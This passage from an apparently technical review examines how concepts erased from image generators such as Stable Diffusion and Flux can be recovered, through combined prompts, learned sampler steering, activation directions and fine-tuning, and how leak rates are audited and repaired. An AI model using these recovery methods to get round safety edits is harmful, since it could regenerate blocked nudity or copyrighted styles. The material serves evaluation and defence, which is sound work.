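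where g* is the original model's guidance, y is the replacement that the edit introduces, and λ is the degree of modification. They assume that λ is close to 1 at the erased concept and falls exponentially with distance from it, because the training loss applies only at or near that concept. A prompt that combines the concept with something unrelated is then further away and keeps more of its old guidance. Subtracting the guidance for the unrelated part leaves something close to the blocked direction.

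Suppose guidance consists of two numbers, one for Van Gogh's style and one for an unrelated object. The original model gives (1, 0) for the style, (0, 1) for the object and (1, 1) for both together. An edit changes the style's guidance to (0, 0), reduces the guidance for both together by 40 percent, to (0.6, 0.6), and leaves the object's guidance unchanged. Subtracting the object's guidance from the guidance for both together gives (0.6, −0.4), which recovers 60 percent of the style's original guidance but also pushes away from the object.

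A similar calculation applies to methods that redirect a concept c to an anchor a. If the edit leaves the anchor's own guidance unchanged, then

g(c) − g(a) = (1 − λ(c)) · [g*(c) − g*(a)]

At λ = 0.9, a tenth of the original difference remains in the same direction, so stronger guidance can enlarge it. Only λ = 1 removes it completely. Petsiuk and Saenko recommend broad anchors, such as "robot" for R2-D2, because subtracting the guidance for robots also subtracts much of what makes up R2-D2.

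They tested Kumari and colleagues' method, ESD-u and UCE on objects and cartoon or film characters. A picture counted as a success if its CLIP score exceeded a chosen percentile of the original model's scores. Combined guidance raised the success rate at every percentile they tried. It worked less well against Kumari and colleagues' method after 200 training steps than after 100. ESD-u and UCE also resisted it better, but the success rates against them still rose several times over.

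This route gives the model no pictures of the concept, so success is better evidence that the model has retained the concept than success at filling in a masked image. The mathematical argument is looser, because Petsiuk and Saenko prove that the blocked guidance returns in the limit of infinite distance from the erased concept, but a real combined prompt lies at a finite distance, and guidance isn't always additive.

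The probe also works without access to the model's weights if a service accepts several weighted prompts at once, as some commercial services did when the paper appeared. Petsiuk and Saenko say that to close this route, a developer would have to change the model's outputs for all concepts, not just those near the target. That conflicts with the usual aim of leaving other concepts unchanged.

### Learning how to steer

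Petsiuk and Saenko chose their combinations by hand. In *Revoking Amnesia*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small network, called a policy, to adjust each sampling step. Their probe, RevAm, keeps the prompt and the erased model's weights fixed. They tested it on Flux.1 [dev], a newer image generator that predicts a velocity, v, rather than the noise. The velocity gives the direction and size of the next change to the latent.

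At each step, the policy chooses a scale ρ and an angle φ within narrow limits, and the sampler uses

v′ = ρ · ‖v‖ · (cos φ · u + sin φ · n)

The vector u is the direction of v. The probe gets n by taking the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt and keeping only the part at right angles to u. The policy therefore turns the sampler towards or away from the prompt's remaining influence. If an edit has reversed that influence, as ESD's training target does, turning the sampler the opposite way could restore it.

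The policy learns by trial and error. For each prompt, it makes a small group of pictures, and detectors and vision-language models score them. Training then favours the adjustments that led to pictures with above-average scores. In a test on erased celebrities, this training raised the best classification score from 77.4 to 94.3 percent and cut the average number of rounds from 8.2 to 2.4.

The next table gives results for two painters, with 50 prompts each. EraseAnything is an erasure method made for Flux. Each cell gives the share of prompts for which the classifier's top three choices included the painter, using the name alone, UnlearnDiffAtk and RevAm.

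| Method | Van Gogh | Picasso |
|---|---|---|
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 12% / 60% / 62% | 18% / 92% / 100% |
| ESD | 2% / 24% / 28% | 10% / 82% / 92% |
| EraseAnything | 2% / 20% / 32% | 14% / 62% / 88% |

RevAm's advantage is small for Van Gogh and larger for Picasso, especially against EraseAnything. When only the classifier's top prediction counted, RevAm recovered Van Gogh for only 6 to 20 percent of prompts. RevAm's speed advantage is clearer. In the nudity and violence tests, it took 2.4 minutes per prompt, while UnlearnDiffAtk took more than 30.

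Gao and colleagues conclude that erasure redirects sampling and leaves the knowledge in place. Their evidence is that the model's predictions change after erasure. For ESD, the cosine similarity between the predictions before and after falls from 0.85 at the first step to 0.52 at the last. But any edit that changes a model's pictures has to change its predictions, including one that destroys the concept, so this comparison can't show whether the knowledge remains.

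It is also hard to tell from the recovery rates how much knowledge of a concept a model retains. The search uses the classifier that scores the styles as one of its rewards, so the policy can learn to satisfy that classifier in particular. The search can make up to 45 pictures per prompt and stops at the first success. In the nudity test, RevAm raised ESD's rate from 15 to 92 percent at the stronger of two erasure settings, but it also raised the original model's rate from 44 to 100 percent. Part of the increase therefore comes from steering that makes the concept more likely in any model, erased or not.

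## Changed activations and further training

RevAm steers the sampler from outside the denoiser. Someone with access to the weights can also intervene inside it, by altering the activations as the model runs or by training the weights a little more. Both methods can bring back erased concepts, but they may also supply the concept themselves, since activations copied from the original model and training images both carry information about it. A high recovery rate is evidence that information about the concept survived erasure only if a model without that information would do worse under the same method.

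### Building a direction from matched prompts

In November 2026, Shi and colleagues published SAE-Audit, a probe that adds a fixed direction to an erased model's activations. It doesn't change the model's weights, the prompt or the starting noise. The auditor needs both the original and the erased model.

The audit starts from pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, such as "cat" in the first and "dog" in the second. Shi and colleagues wrote 20 pairs for each of 13 concepts, covering five kinds of scene, and ran each pair with ten seeds. They kept a case only if the original model drew the concept for the first prompt but not the second, and the erased model failed to draw it for the first. They used three kinds of scene to build the probe, one to set its strength and one to test the probe.

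Next, they chose three of 38 places in the denoiser where the original model responds strongly to the change of word. They tried two rules for choosing them. One divides the average response by its variation across prompts and seeds, and the other by the usual size of the activations at that place.

At each place, they trained a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind SAeUron, on the original model's activations only. The same features can then describe the erased model too. For each feature, let μ_N be the average difference in strength between "cat" and "dog" prompts in the original model, σ the spread of that difference, and μ_E the average difference in the erased model. The audit ranks features by

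A(1 − R), with A = |μ_N| / σ and R = μ_E / μ_N

where R is limited to values between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature is 2.0 stronger for cats in the original model, with a spread of 0.5, and only 0.2 stronger after erasure. Then A is 4, R is 0.1 and the score is 3.6. If the feature were still 1.8 stronger after erasure, it would score 0.4. High scores therefore go to features that responded reliably to cats until the edit weakened the response.

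The ten highest-scoring features at each place keep their original differences μ_N, and all other features get zero. This gives a vector π, which the autoencoder's decoder matrix W_d turns into a direction. The probe adds that direction to the activation h:

h′ = h + α · s ⊙ (W_d π)

α is the strength, and s rescales each number to the size of the model's own activations. The direction is the same at every position in the picture and at every sampling step, and it is added only to the prompted branch. As a control, Shi and colleagues assigned the same values to randomly chosen features.

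### Objects return more often than styles

Shi and colleagues applied the audit to six erasers, and 67 of the 78 combinations of eraser and concept had enough usable cases. The table gives the share of test pictures in which a detector found the concept, for four of the erasers and eight of the concepts. The last column gives the highest rate that random directions reached with any of these four erasers.

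| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE | Random, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% | 0% |
| Truck | 96% | 79% | 62% | 34% | 8% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% | 6% |
| Van Gogh | 12% | 0% | 15% | – | 0% |
| Monet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% | 0% |
| Pikachu | 9% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 4% | 55% | 3% | 0% |

With the other two erasers included, nudity returned in 48 to 77 percent of pictures, Van Gogh's style in at most 15 percent and Pikachu in at most 25 percent. Seurat is the exception among the styles. When Shi and colleagues rechecked two of the Seurat results, the classification depended on whether "pointillism" was available as a competing label, so the direction may restore a dotted surface rather than Seurat's own style.

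The rates in the table are probably too high, because they show the better result from the two rules for choosing places, which were compared on the same test scenes. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory. They then ran a new test of cats erased with UCE, with the whole procedure fixed in advance. The direction produced cats in 7 of 48 pictures, random directions in none and the original model in 21. Part of the drop from 76 percent occurred because the earlier test kept only cases in which the original model had drawn a cat. Even so, the direction produced only a third as many cats as the original model.

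Human judgements were more favourable. Three raters looked at a sample of 20 pictures from the same eraser and found that 10 showed a recognisable cat in the scene that the prompt described. The count was 1 of 20 for random directions and 16 of 20 for the original model.

Detectors also count fragments of an object as the object. After the intervention, the detector found bicycles in 100 percent of pictures under four erasers, but bicycle frames often filled the whole image. With one of the two rules for choosing where to intervene, it found the person who should also have been in the picture only 1 percent of the time, compared with at least 99 percent before the intervention.

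The low rates for styles are weak evidence that the styles are gone, because each rate reflects only one direction added at a few places in the network, and another direction may succeed. When Shi and colleagues added the full average difference between activations, instead of 30 selected features, Van Gogh's style returned in 65 percent of pictures under UCE. Monet's returned in 88 percent under ESD-u, where the selected features had recovered nothing. Those pictures had the brushwork without the composition. A learned embedding recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD-x in every test picture.

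### How much the direction supplies

Shi and colleagues tested what the direction does when the prompt doesn't name the concept. They added an earlier version of the cat direction to a model with cats erased by ESD-x, and prompted it for dogs. A detector found a cat in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 without the direction and 3 with a random one. The number of pictures with a recognisable dog fell from 32 to 20. With truck prompts, cats appeared in 5 of 40 pictures. So the direction carries enough information to produce a cat even when the prompt names something else.

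The direction carries little detail. The same numbers go to every position, so they don't determine where the ears belong, and the erased model must supply the arrangement. The choice of direction also matters. Under the more successful rule for choosing places, the intended direction recovered the concept in 40 percent of pictures on average, compared with 4 percent for a different concept's direction scaled to the same size.

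Five of the six erasers change only cross-attention, so the erased model's other layers are identical to the original's and can still turn a cat-like activation into a cat. ESD-u changes those other layers instead. With it, cats returned in only 10 percent of pictures and fire hydrants in 18 percent, but trucks returned in 79 percent and bicycles in 100 percent.

Shi and colleagues say that how much information is left after erasure remains unresolved. The invented-object control suggested for the handover test would help here too. An auditor could teach the object to a copy of the original model, extract a direction for it from the copy, and add that direction to the untouched original. If the object appeared, that would show that the direction alone is enough to supply it.

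Shi and colleagues' selection of features is also open to doubt. In another comparison on the new cat scenes, at equal strength, their features recovered cats in 8 of 48 pictures, while features chosen by SAeUron's rule recovered them in 21. SAeUron's rule selects features by how strongly they respond to the concept, regardless of how the edit changed them. An auditor may therefore not need to know which features the edit weakened.

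### A few minutes of retraining

The second route changes the weights themselves. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five artists' styles, then retrained the erased models in two ways. One was DreamBooth, which trains a model on a few pictures of a subject and ties them to a made-up word. The other reverses ESD's training. For a concept c and a broader anchor a, such as "building" for "church", it trains the prediction for c towards

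target = ε(a) + γ[ε(c) − ε(∅)]

This target adds the prompt's influence, which ESD subtracts. DreamBooth ran for 500 steps and the reversed training for about 200. In a timing test on one object, both took less than seven minutes on one graphics card.

The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten.

| Eraser | Original model | After erasure | Reversed training | DreamBooth |
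|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that both erasers suppress concepts without removing them. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it lacks a control model that never learned the objects.

The original model probably supplied the predictions in the target for the reversed training, in which case the training copied the objects back into the weights. The paper's formula doesn't make clear which model supplied them, and its discussion suggests that the erased model did. If so, the training added no outside information about the object's appearance, and the object's return would be strong evidence of recall. But in a model that has learned ESD's target, the difference ε(c) − ε(∅) points away from the concept, so adding it should push the output further from the concept. The retrained ESD models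 also ended up close to the original on most objects, with French horns at 100 percent against 99.75 in the original and golf balls at 95 against 93.

DreamBooth supplies the concept through its training pictures. In the style tests on ESD, the similarity between pictures and the style's name averaged 0.22 for the original model, 0.09 after erasure and 0.67 after DreamBooth. A score three times the original model's can't come from recovering what was erased alone. It is also far above the usual range for CLIP, around 0.3, so the scores may not be comparable. DreamBooth doesn't always restore the concept, either. Golf balls still appeared in 68.5 percent of pictures after erasure with UCE, but in only 15 percent after DreamBooth was then applied.

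### What a few paintings can teach

The nearly art-free model that Ren and colleagues trained provides a baseline for styles. With small add-ons, each trained on one artist's paintings (22 on average), it scored 0.34 on a measure of similarity to the artist's real works. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.22 when the prompt named the artist, though Ren and colleagues estimate that about a third of its training pictures contained artwork.

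They also trained the same kind of add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.4. People who compared pictures restyled by the two versions had no clear preference. Stable Diffusion's far greater earlier exposure to art made little visible difference once both models had trained on the same paintings. Few-image training is therefore a poor test of what an erased model retains about a style, and Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth results for styles don't beat this baseline. Their object results have no such baseline, because a model trained on photographs already has churches and golf balls in its training data.

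Learned embeddings can defeat concept erasure. Ren and colleagues used textual inversion to learn a word for Van Gogh's style from his paintings. The learned word produced the style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in a model trained without art. An embedding alone apparently can't supply a style if the weights contain nothing to build it from.

This answers much of the objection to Pham and colleagues' test, in which learned embeddings recovered artists' styles from erased models. Those models must have kept some information that the art-free model lacks. That information may not be specific to Van Gogh, because an erased model can still imitate many other painters and could combine what it learned from them. The baseline is also weak, because Ren and colleagues show sample pictures for one artist and give no success rate, and their model has a different text encoder and far less training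 data.

### Training on unrelated pictures

Training on pictures that don't show the erased concept removes most of the doubt about whether the model relearned it from them, since a model can't learn a face or an object from pictures that don't contain it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasers this way in *Unstable Unlearning* and called the return of the erased concept "concept resurgence". In one test, they erased 100 celebrities and then trained the model on 250 generated pictures of ten others. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and trained on pictures of subjects such as trout, bees and roses. For six of the erasers, the table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found the erased concepts before and after this training.

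| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% / 95.0% | 19.2% / 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% / 69.3% | 0.2% / 99.5% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% / 89.3% | 39.9% / 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% / 93.9% | 83.1% / 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% / 39.1% | 4.5% / 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% / 0.4% | 2.3% / 3.0% |

Portraits of ten people can't teach a model what 100 other people look like, so ESD's rise to 95 percent is the clearest evidence among these experiments that the weights had kept what the edit was supposed to remove. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't name the generator that made the training pictures. If it was the original model, training on its output could have moved the edited weights closer to the original ones overall. The faces would still have had to come from knowledge in the edited weights, unless the pictures carried invisible traces of the original model.

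UCE hardly changed, even though the researchers retrained all of its weights, a harder test than the small LoRA modules most other models got. But Pham and colleagues recovered erased faces from UCE models with learned embeddings, so UCE had not destroyed its concepts. Training on unrelated pictures measures how firmly an edit stays in place. It can show that a model kept a concept, but it can't rule that out when the concept doesn't return.

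Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation using a simplified denoiser that predicts the noise as W · z_t, where W is a matrix. They define perfect erasure as a W that gives no output in the concept's directions, and they prove that training on other pictures can change W in those directions again. But such a change need not restore the concept, so the proof leaves open why the faces come back. Suppose ᾱ_t = 0.5 and the new training pictures contain nothing in one of these directions. The best weight for that direction is then 1/√0.5, or about 1.41. With this weight, the denoiser treats everything in that direction as noise and removes it, including the concept.

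In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) made their training pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to avoid contamination from the original model. They trained in ten stages, starting with subjects close in meaning to the erased concept and moving to more distant ones. They counted a concept as restored when a classifier recognised it in at least 30 percent of pictures and its CLIP score was close to the original model's.

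Golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after 50 training pictures. Some of this recovery could be new learning, because the first pictures showed the most closely related subjects. Van Gogh's style returned only at stage 6, and its rate peaked at 71 percent. After erasure with ESD-x or UCE, the style never reached the threshold, although its rate under UCE rose from 11 to 24 percent. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ESD-u is more fragile because it edits the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning changes.

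The effect can also be much smaller. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns and then trained the models on four pictures of a dog, as a user might to personalise a generator. After DreamBooth training, the share of pictures showing guns rose from 2 to 24 percent under ESD and from 8 to 10 percent under UCE. With LoRA, the share under ESD rose only to 6 percent. Several differences could explain the larger effect in the celebrity test. That test erased 100 faces rather than one concept, and it then trained on more faces, whereas a dog has little in common with a gun. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that, for ESD, resurgence grew with the number of erased concepts.

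### Making the edit last

Aladawi and colleagues' defence gives an erased model 100 further training steps, restricted so that they don't disturb its response to a set of visually similar subjects. For Van Gogh's style under ESD-u, this lowered the peak after fine-tuning from 71.4 to 28.6 percent. They describe this as complete protection, but 28.6 percent is just below their 30 percent threshold. With the defence, golf balls returned at stage 4 instead of stage 1. The restriction applies only to the developer's training steps, so it can't guarantee anything about a later user's.

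Li and colleagues' defence, SHACE, builds on TICoE, the method that combined varied descriptions with pictures. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads. SHACE finds the 30 heads whose output changes least when people fine-tune a model, and leaves them untouched during erasure. After DreamBooth training on the dog, guns appeared in 6 percent of pictures, compared with 34 percent when the erasure could change every head.

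The choice of heads mattered less than the theory predicts. Leaving 30 random heads untouched gave 4 percent, as did leaving the 30 least stable ones. The stable heads did better under UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt search, with a recovery rate of 16 percent after fine-tuning, compared with 42 percent for random heads. But most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10 and 34 percent.

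Li and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor other edits to the weights offer a general guarantee against training on the erased concept itself.

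## Estimating the probability that the concept still appears

A recovery rate depends on how long someone searches. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran three kinds of prompt search on erased versions of SD-Turbo, a faster relative of Stable Diffusion. No search succeeded within 100 queries, but by 10,000 the recovery rate had reached 8 percent for ESD and 65 percent for UCE, and it was still rising.

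A developer may simply want to know how often the erased model produces the concept when nobody is searching for it. Zhu proposed two ways to measure this. One is to generate a large number of pictures in the ordinary way and count how many contain the concept. The other, least-action auditing, estimates how hard an auditor would have to push the sampler to make the concept appear.

### Counting pictures

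Zhu generated 1,500 pictures from each erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ordinary guidance, random starting noise and prompts that name the concept. A detector then counted how many pictures showed it. For k detections in N pictures, the upper end p_U of the exact 95 percent interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, solves

P(k or fewer detections | p_U) = 0.025

and the lower end solves the same equation for k or more detections. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a one-sided version for language models. It assumes nothing about the model's output except that the samples are independent. With no detections in 1,500 pictures, the equation becomes (1 − p_U)^1500 = 0.025, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.25 percent.

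The table gives the leak rates for nudity. The last column uses 931 indirect prompts from the benchmark that Schramowski and colleagues compiled.

| Model | Explicit prompts (95% interval) | Indirect prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.2% (86.5–89.8%) | 19.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 85.5% (83.7–87.3%) | 14.1% |
| UCE | 16.4% (14.6–18.4%) | 9.9% |
| ESD | 9.8% (8.3–11.4%) | 1.9% |
| RECE | 1.4% (0.9–2.1%) | 1.4% |

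Safe Latent Diffusion probably helps a little. It reduced detections by about 3 percent on explicit prompts and 28 percent on indirect ones. Zhu calls its rate and the original model's statistically indistinguishable, and their intervals do overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03.

Zhu also describes the weight edits as stable across the two sets of prompts. RECE's rate is stable, but ESD's differs by a factor of five, about as much as the original model's. The ESD weights came from the version that changes only cross-attention, which Gandikota and colleagues don't recommend for nudity, so 9.8 percent may not be the best that ESD can do.

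Erased objects also appeared much less often with RECE than with UCE. Churches appeared in 7.0 percent of RECE's pictures and 85.9 percent of UCE's, garbage trucks in 1.3 and 76.7 percent, and parachutes in 1.3 and 21.4 percent. In UCE's own test, churches appeared in only 8.4 percent of pictures. Part of the gap between the two UCE results for churches probably comes from the counting rule, because Zhu counted a picture if the object was among the classifier's top five guesses. The confidence interval covers only sampling error, and a different detector or counting rule can move the rate far outside it.

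RECE produced no golf balls in 1,500 pictures, but the upper end of the interval is still 2,500 golf balls per million pictures. Narrowing the interval by direct counting would take many more samples.

### Probability as effort

The second measure starts from stochastic sampling, which adds fresh Gaussian noise at each step. Suppose an auditor adds a push v_t to the noise at step t, where the push can depend on the run so far. If P is the distribution of ordinary runs and Q is the distribution of pushed runs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. It is the average of log(Q(run)/P(run)) over pushed runs.

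For a single Gaussian number with a push of v, the divergence is v²/2. Over a whole run, the contributions add up:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[½ Σ_t ‖v_t‖²]

The right-hand side is the control energy. Now let E be the event that the finished picture shows the concept, and suppose the pushes always bring it about. Ordinary runs that happen to show the concept have the distribution P(run | E) = P(run) / P(E). Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

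KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P(· | E)) − log P(E)

A divergence is never negative, so the control energy can't be less than −log P(E). It equals that value only if the pushed runs have the same distribution as ordinary runs that happened to reach the concept.

With many small steps, there is a push that achieves this. Du, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, use it to study events such as protein folding, which ordinary simulations seldom produce. The best push at any moment points in the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of eventual success. Therefore

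least control energy = −log P(E)

A concept that appears in 90 percent of pictures needs an energy of 0.1, and one that appears in one picture in a thousand needs 6.9. By the earlier definition, erasure is complete to level δ if the least energy exceeds −log δ on every route.

In principle, this measure avoids a problem with many of the probes described so far, which may supply part of the concept themselves. The energy includes everything the auditor's pushes add. If the model draws a church only when pushed hard, the energy is high.

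### A check on one number

Suppose a sampler starts at zero and adds many tiny Gaussian steps, so that the final number follows a standard Gaussian distribution. As in the earlier example, any result above 2 counts as the concept. Such a result has probability 0.0228, so the least energy should be −log 0.0228 = 3.78.

A constant push that moves the average result to 2 has a penalty of 2²/2 = 2, but it succeeds only half the time. Moving the average to 4 raises the penalty to 8 and still fails in about 2 percent of runs. The best push adjusts during each run, strengthening when the result is falling short and weakening when success is nearly certain.

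To find the energy the best push uses, let h(x, t) be the probability that an ordinary run at x at time t will finish above 2. The best push is the gradient of log h. Stochastic calculus shows that the average rise in log h equals the energy spent. Since h is 0.0228 at the start and 1 at the end of every successful run, the total energy is log 1 − log 0.0228 = 3.78, which agrees with the identity.

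The erased sampler in the earlier example halved its output, so the concept required a Gaussian number above 4. The least energy is then 10.36, which is 6.58 higher than for the original sampler. Since 6.58 is the natural logarithm of about 700, erasure made the concept about 700 times rarer.

The answer changes if the sampler adds no random noise. From a fixed start at zero, a steady push to 2 always succeeds and gives a value of 2, while a push to 4 gives 8. Both are below the correct values of 3.78 and 10.36, although the value for 4 is still the larger of the two.

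### Using the pushes to count rare events

The pushes can also help an auditor estimate a probability that is too small to measure by counting successes in ordinary runs. In importance sampling, the auditor generates pushed runs and weights each successful one by P(run)/Q(run) to correct for the push. The average weight, counting failures as zero, is an unbiased estimate of P(E).

In the one-number example, moving the average to 2 gives each successful result x a weight of exp(2 − 2x). The weighted estimate needs about 18 times fewer samples than direct counting for the same precision. For results above 4, with the average moved to 4, it needs about 7,000 times fewer.

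Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do the same with language models. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweight the answers to estimate the unaltered model's rate. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Zhu tested importance sampling on a two-dimensional diffusion model, where the true probabilities are known. It gave an estimate of 2.9 in a billion for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. Importance sampling would be much harder with a full image generator, because a handful of runs would dominate the average. For a fixed series of pushes with energy 100, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 14, so typical weights differ by factors of a million or more.

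### The estimate for an image generator

For Stable Diffusion, Zhu looks for pushes u_t that minimise

½ Σ_t ‖u_t‖² Δt + λ · max(0, τ − s(x))

where Δt is the step size, s(x) is a detector's score for the finished picture x, τ is the score that counts as success, and λ sets the penalty for falling short. The use of a penalty has a basis in the theory. *On Some Extensions of the Boué-Dupuis Variational Formula* (2024) describes a general result, widely used to study rare events, that covers costs of this kind as well as strict success or failure. The search runs backwards through the whole sampling process to work out how each push affects the picture. The model's weights stay fixed, and the prompt names the concept.

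This calculation departs from the theory by using a deterministic sampler and finding one fixed series of pushes for each starting noise, instead of pushes that respond to random events. With a stochastic sampler, pushes that always succeed give an upper bound on −log P(E). Zhu writes that any successful push gives this bound, but that can fail without the noise. In the one-number example, an energy of 2 was enough to produce an event whose true −log P(E) is 3.78.

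If the search uses only one detector, it may also find a picture that the detector classifies as the concept but a person wouldn't recognise. Zhu therefore requires CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, to agree. The score is the lower of their two rescaled results, so a high result from one can't make up for a low result from the other.

Requiring both detectors to agree makes it harder for a picture without the concept to pass, but doesn't rule this out, because the search tries to satisfy both. One of the final pictures Zhu shows from an ESD model is nearly blank. The search can also fail. It found a picture that both detectors accepted in all eight UCE models but in only two of the five ESD models. For the other three, Zhu records the energy of the best failed attempt and treats it as an underestimate of the energy needed. But a poor search can waste energy, so the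 energy needed could be lower than the recorded value.

The pushes have most of their effect early in sampling, when the latent is still mostly noise. For churches erased with RECE, removing the pushes from the first half of sampling cut the energy from 173 to 5, and removing them from either half stopped the church from appearing. For parachutes erased with UCE, removing them from the second half made no difference. This is consistent with the handover test, in which a few early steps by the original model were often enough to bring an object back.

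### Does the estimate predict leaks?

Zhu compared the estimates with leak rates that different detectors measured on 1,500 pictures, using 18 combinations of eraser and concept that covered nudity and five objects. The rank correlation was −0.76, so a higher estimated energy generally went with a lower leak rate. In all 18 pairs of erasers compared on the same concept, the eraser with the higher estimated energy leaked less.

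Eleven of those pairs include Safe Latent Diffusion, which had an estimate near zero. Prompting it with the concept's name would have been enough to rank it last. The estimate was also right in all seven pairs without it. If the estimates were unrelated to the leak rates, the chance of that would be about 1 in 96. It would be 1 in 128 if the pairs were independent, but three of them come from ranking the same three nudity erasers.

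A much simpler measure did almost as well. Zhu calculated how far each edit had moved the key and value matrices from their original values, and this distance ordered 18 of 19 pairs correctly. Calculating the distance requires the original weights, while the energy estimate needs only the erased model. Still, it is unclear from this comparison whether the energy estimate captures much beyond the size of the edit.

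The values themselves are far from true probabilities. In the next table, the third column shows the energy that the measured leak rate implies.

| Concept and eraser | Leak rate | −log of leak rate | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, UCE | 16.4% | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Nudity, ESD | 9.8% | 2.3 | 75.5 |
| Nudity, RECE | 1.4% | 4.3 | 224.5 |
| Church, UCE | 85.9% | 0.2 | 75.9 |
| Church, RECE | 7.0% | 2.7 | 279.4 |
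| Parachute, UCE | 21.4% | 1.5 | 156.3 |
| Parachute, RECE | 1.3% | 4.3 | 283.8 |

Taken literally, an energy of 75.9 would mean that UCE produces a church about once in 10³³ pictures, but the classifier found one in most of UCE's pictures. The search may require a much clearer church than the classifier does, and it stops well above the lowest energy. Comparisons between concepts are also unreliable. UCE's estimated energy is far higher for churches than for nudity, which would make churches rarer, but they appeared five times as often.

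Zhu therefore bases every claim on rankings, but even these depend on how long the search runs. When Zhu raised the search budget from 60 to 150 rounds, the estimate fell from 240 to 146 for churches and from 249 to 122 for garbage trucks, both erased with RECE, and from 250 to 143 for parachutes erased with UCE. Zhu says the order didn't change, but by these figures churches went from the lowest of the three to the highest. The differences at 60 rounds were within the 8 to 38 units by which repeated searches vary. The gaps between UCE and RECE on the same object are much larger, so those comparisons are more reliable.

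A low estimate of the push needed to bring the concept back is more informative than a high one. If a small push produces a recognisable church, the image is evidence that the model can still generate churches. A high estimate can't certify that a model is safe, because the search may have missed a smaller push that works.

### Repairing the leaks

The audit also produces examples of what leaked, which a developer can use to improve the edit. Zhu collected the latents of pictures that came from the push search or that the detector had flagged during ordinary sampling. For each latent, Zhu used a search similar to textual inversion to find a text embedding that reproduces it. Zhu then erased those embeddings with UCE's formula and tested the repaired model by generating 1,500 pictures from fresh seeds.

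Three controls used the same formula without the audit's examples. One erased the concept's name again, another erased an embedding found with one round of RECE's method, and the third erased ten random embeddings.

| Extra edit | Nudity after UCE | Churches after RECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 7.1% |
| Audit's embeddings | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Concept's name again | 7.1% | 28.5% |
| One round of RECE's method | 87.2% | 9.5% |
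| Random embeddings | 1.4% | 8.8% |

For nudity, the audit's embeddings brought the count to 0 of 1,500. But random embeddings achieved about 91 percent of the reduction, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing what had leaked. UCE's edit may have been so shallow that almost any further disturbance helped. For churches, the audit's embeddings lowered the leak rate, while every control raised it.

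Results on three other combinations were also mixed. For golf balls erased with UCE, the audit's embeddings cut the leak rate from about 81 percent to 4.1 percent, while random embeddings cut it only to 53.8 percent. For parachutes erased with UCE and garbage trucks erased with RECE, both kinds of embeddings brought the rate close to zero.

The church repair damaged other pictures more than the nudity repair did. Zhu measured an FID of 89 between unrelated pictures made before and after the church repair, compared with 46 for the nudity repair. A gentler version of the church repair lowered the leak rate to 2.3 percent with an FID of 61. A harsher one left a single church in 1,500 pictures, but its FID was 288. The church repair missed two of the goals Zhu had set in advance, those for the remaining leak rate and collateral damage.

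These controls show that the examples matter, at least for churches and golf balls. They don't show that the push search is needed to find them, because some examples came from ordinary sampling. A developer could first try collecting the flagged pictures and erasing what they have in common, which takes less compute than the push search.

### Prompts that the estimate leaves out

Zhu ran the push search with prompts that name the concept. In the earlier three-prompt example, the edit reduced the style's probability to zero for the artist's name, so the least energy for that prompt is infinite, and an audit that used only the name would give this model a perfect result. But the least energy is only −log 0.6 = 0.5 for the painting's title and −log 0.0199 = 3.9 for the empty prompt.

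This limits what a high estimate shows about the model. Zhu interprets the high values for ESD and RECE as evidence that the concept has left the model's predictions, not just its response to the prompt. But an edit that relies on avoidance would also score well when the prompt names the concept. To separate avoidance from destruction, Zhu would have to repeat the search with an empty prompt. This could matter because TINA+, which uses an empty prompt, recovered Van Gogh's style in most cases from models edited with both methods.

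Zhu also compared the estimate with resistance to text searches across 31 erased models and found a correlation of about 0.74. Still, text searches recovered the concept from some models with high estimates. Other models resisted the text search, even though a moderate push brought the concept back, as with parachutes erased by UCE.

Energies for several prompts can be combined. If users choose prompt c with probability π(c), and its least energy is B(c), the energy for the whole mixture is

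B_π = −log Σ_c π(c) · exp(−B(c))

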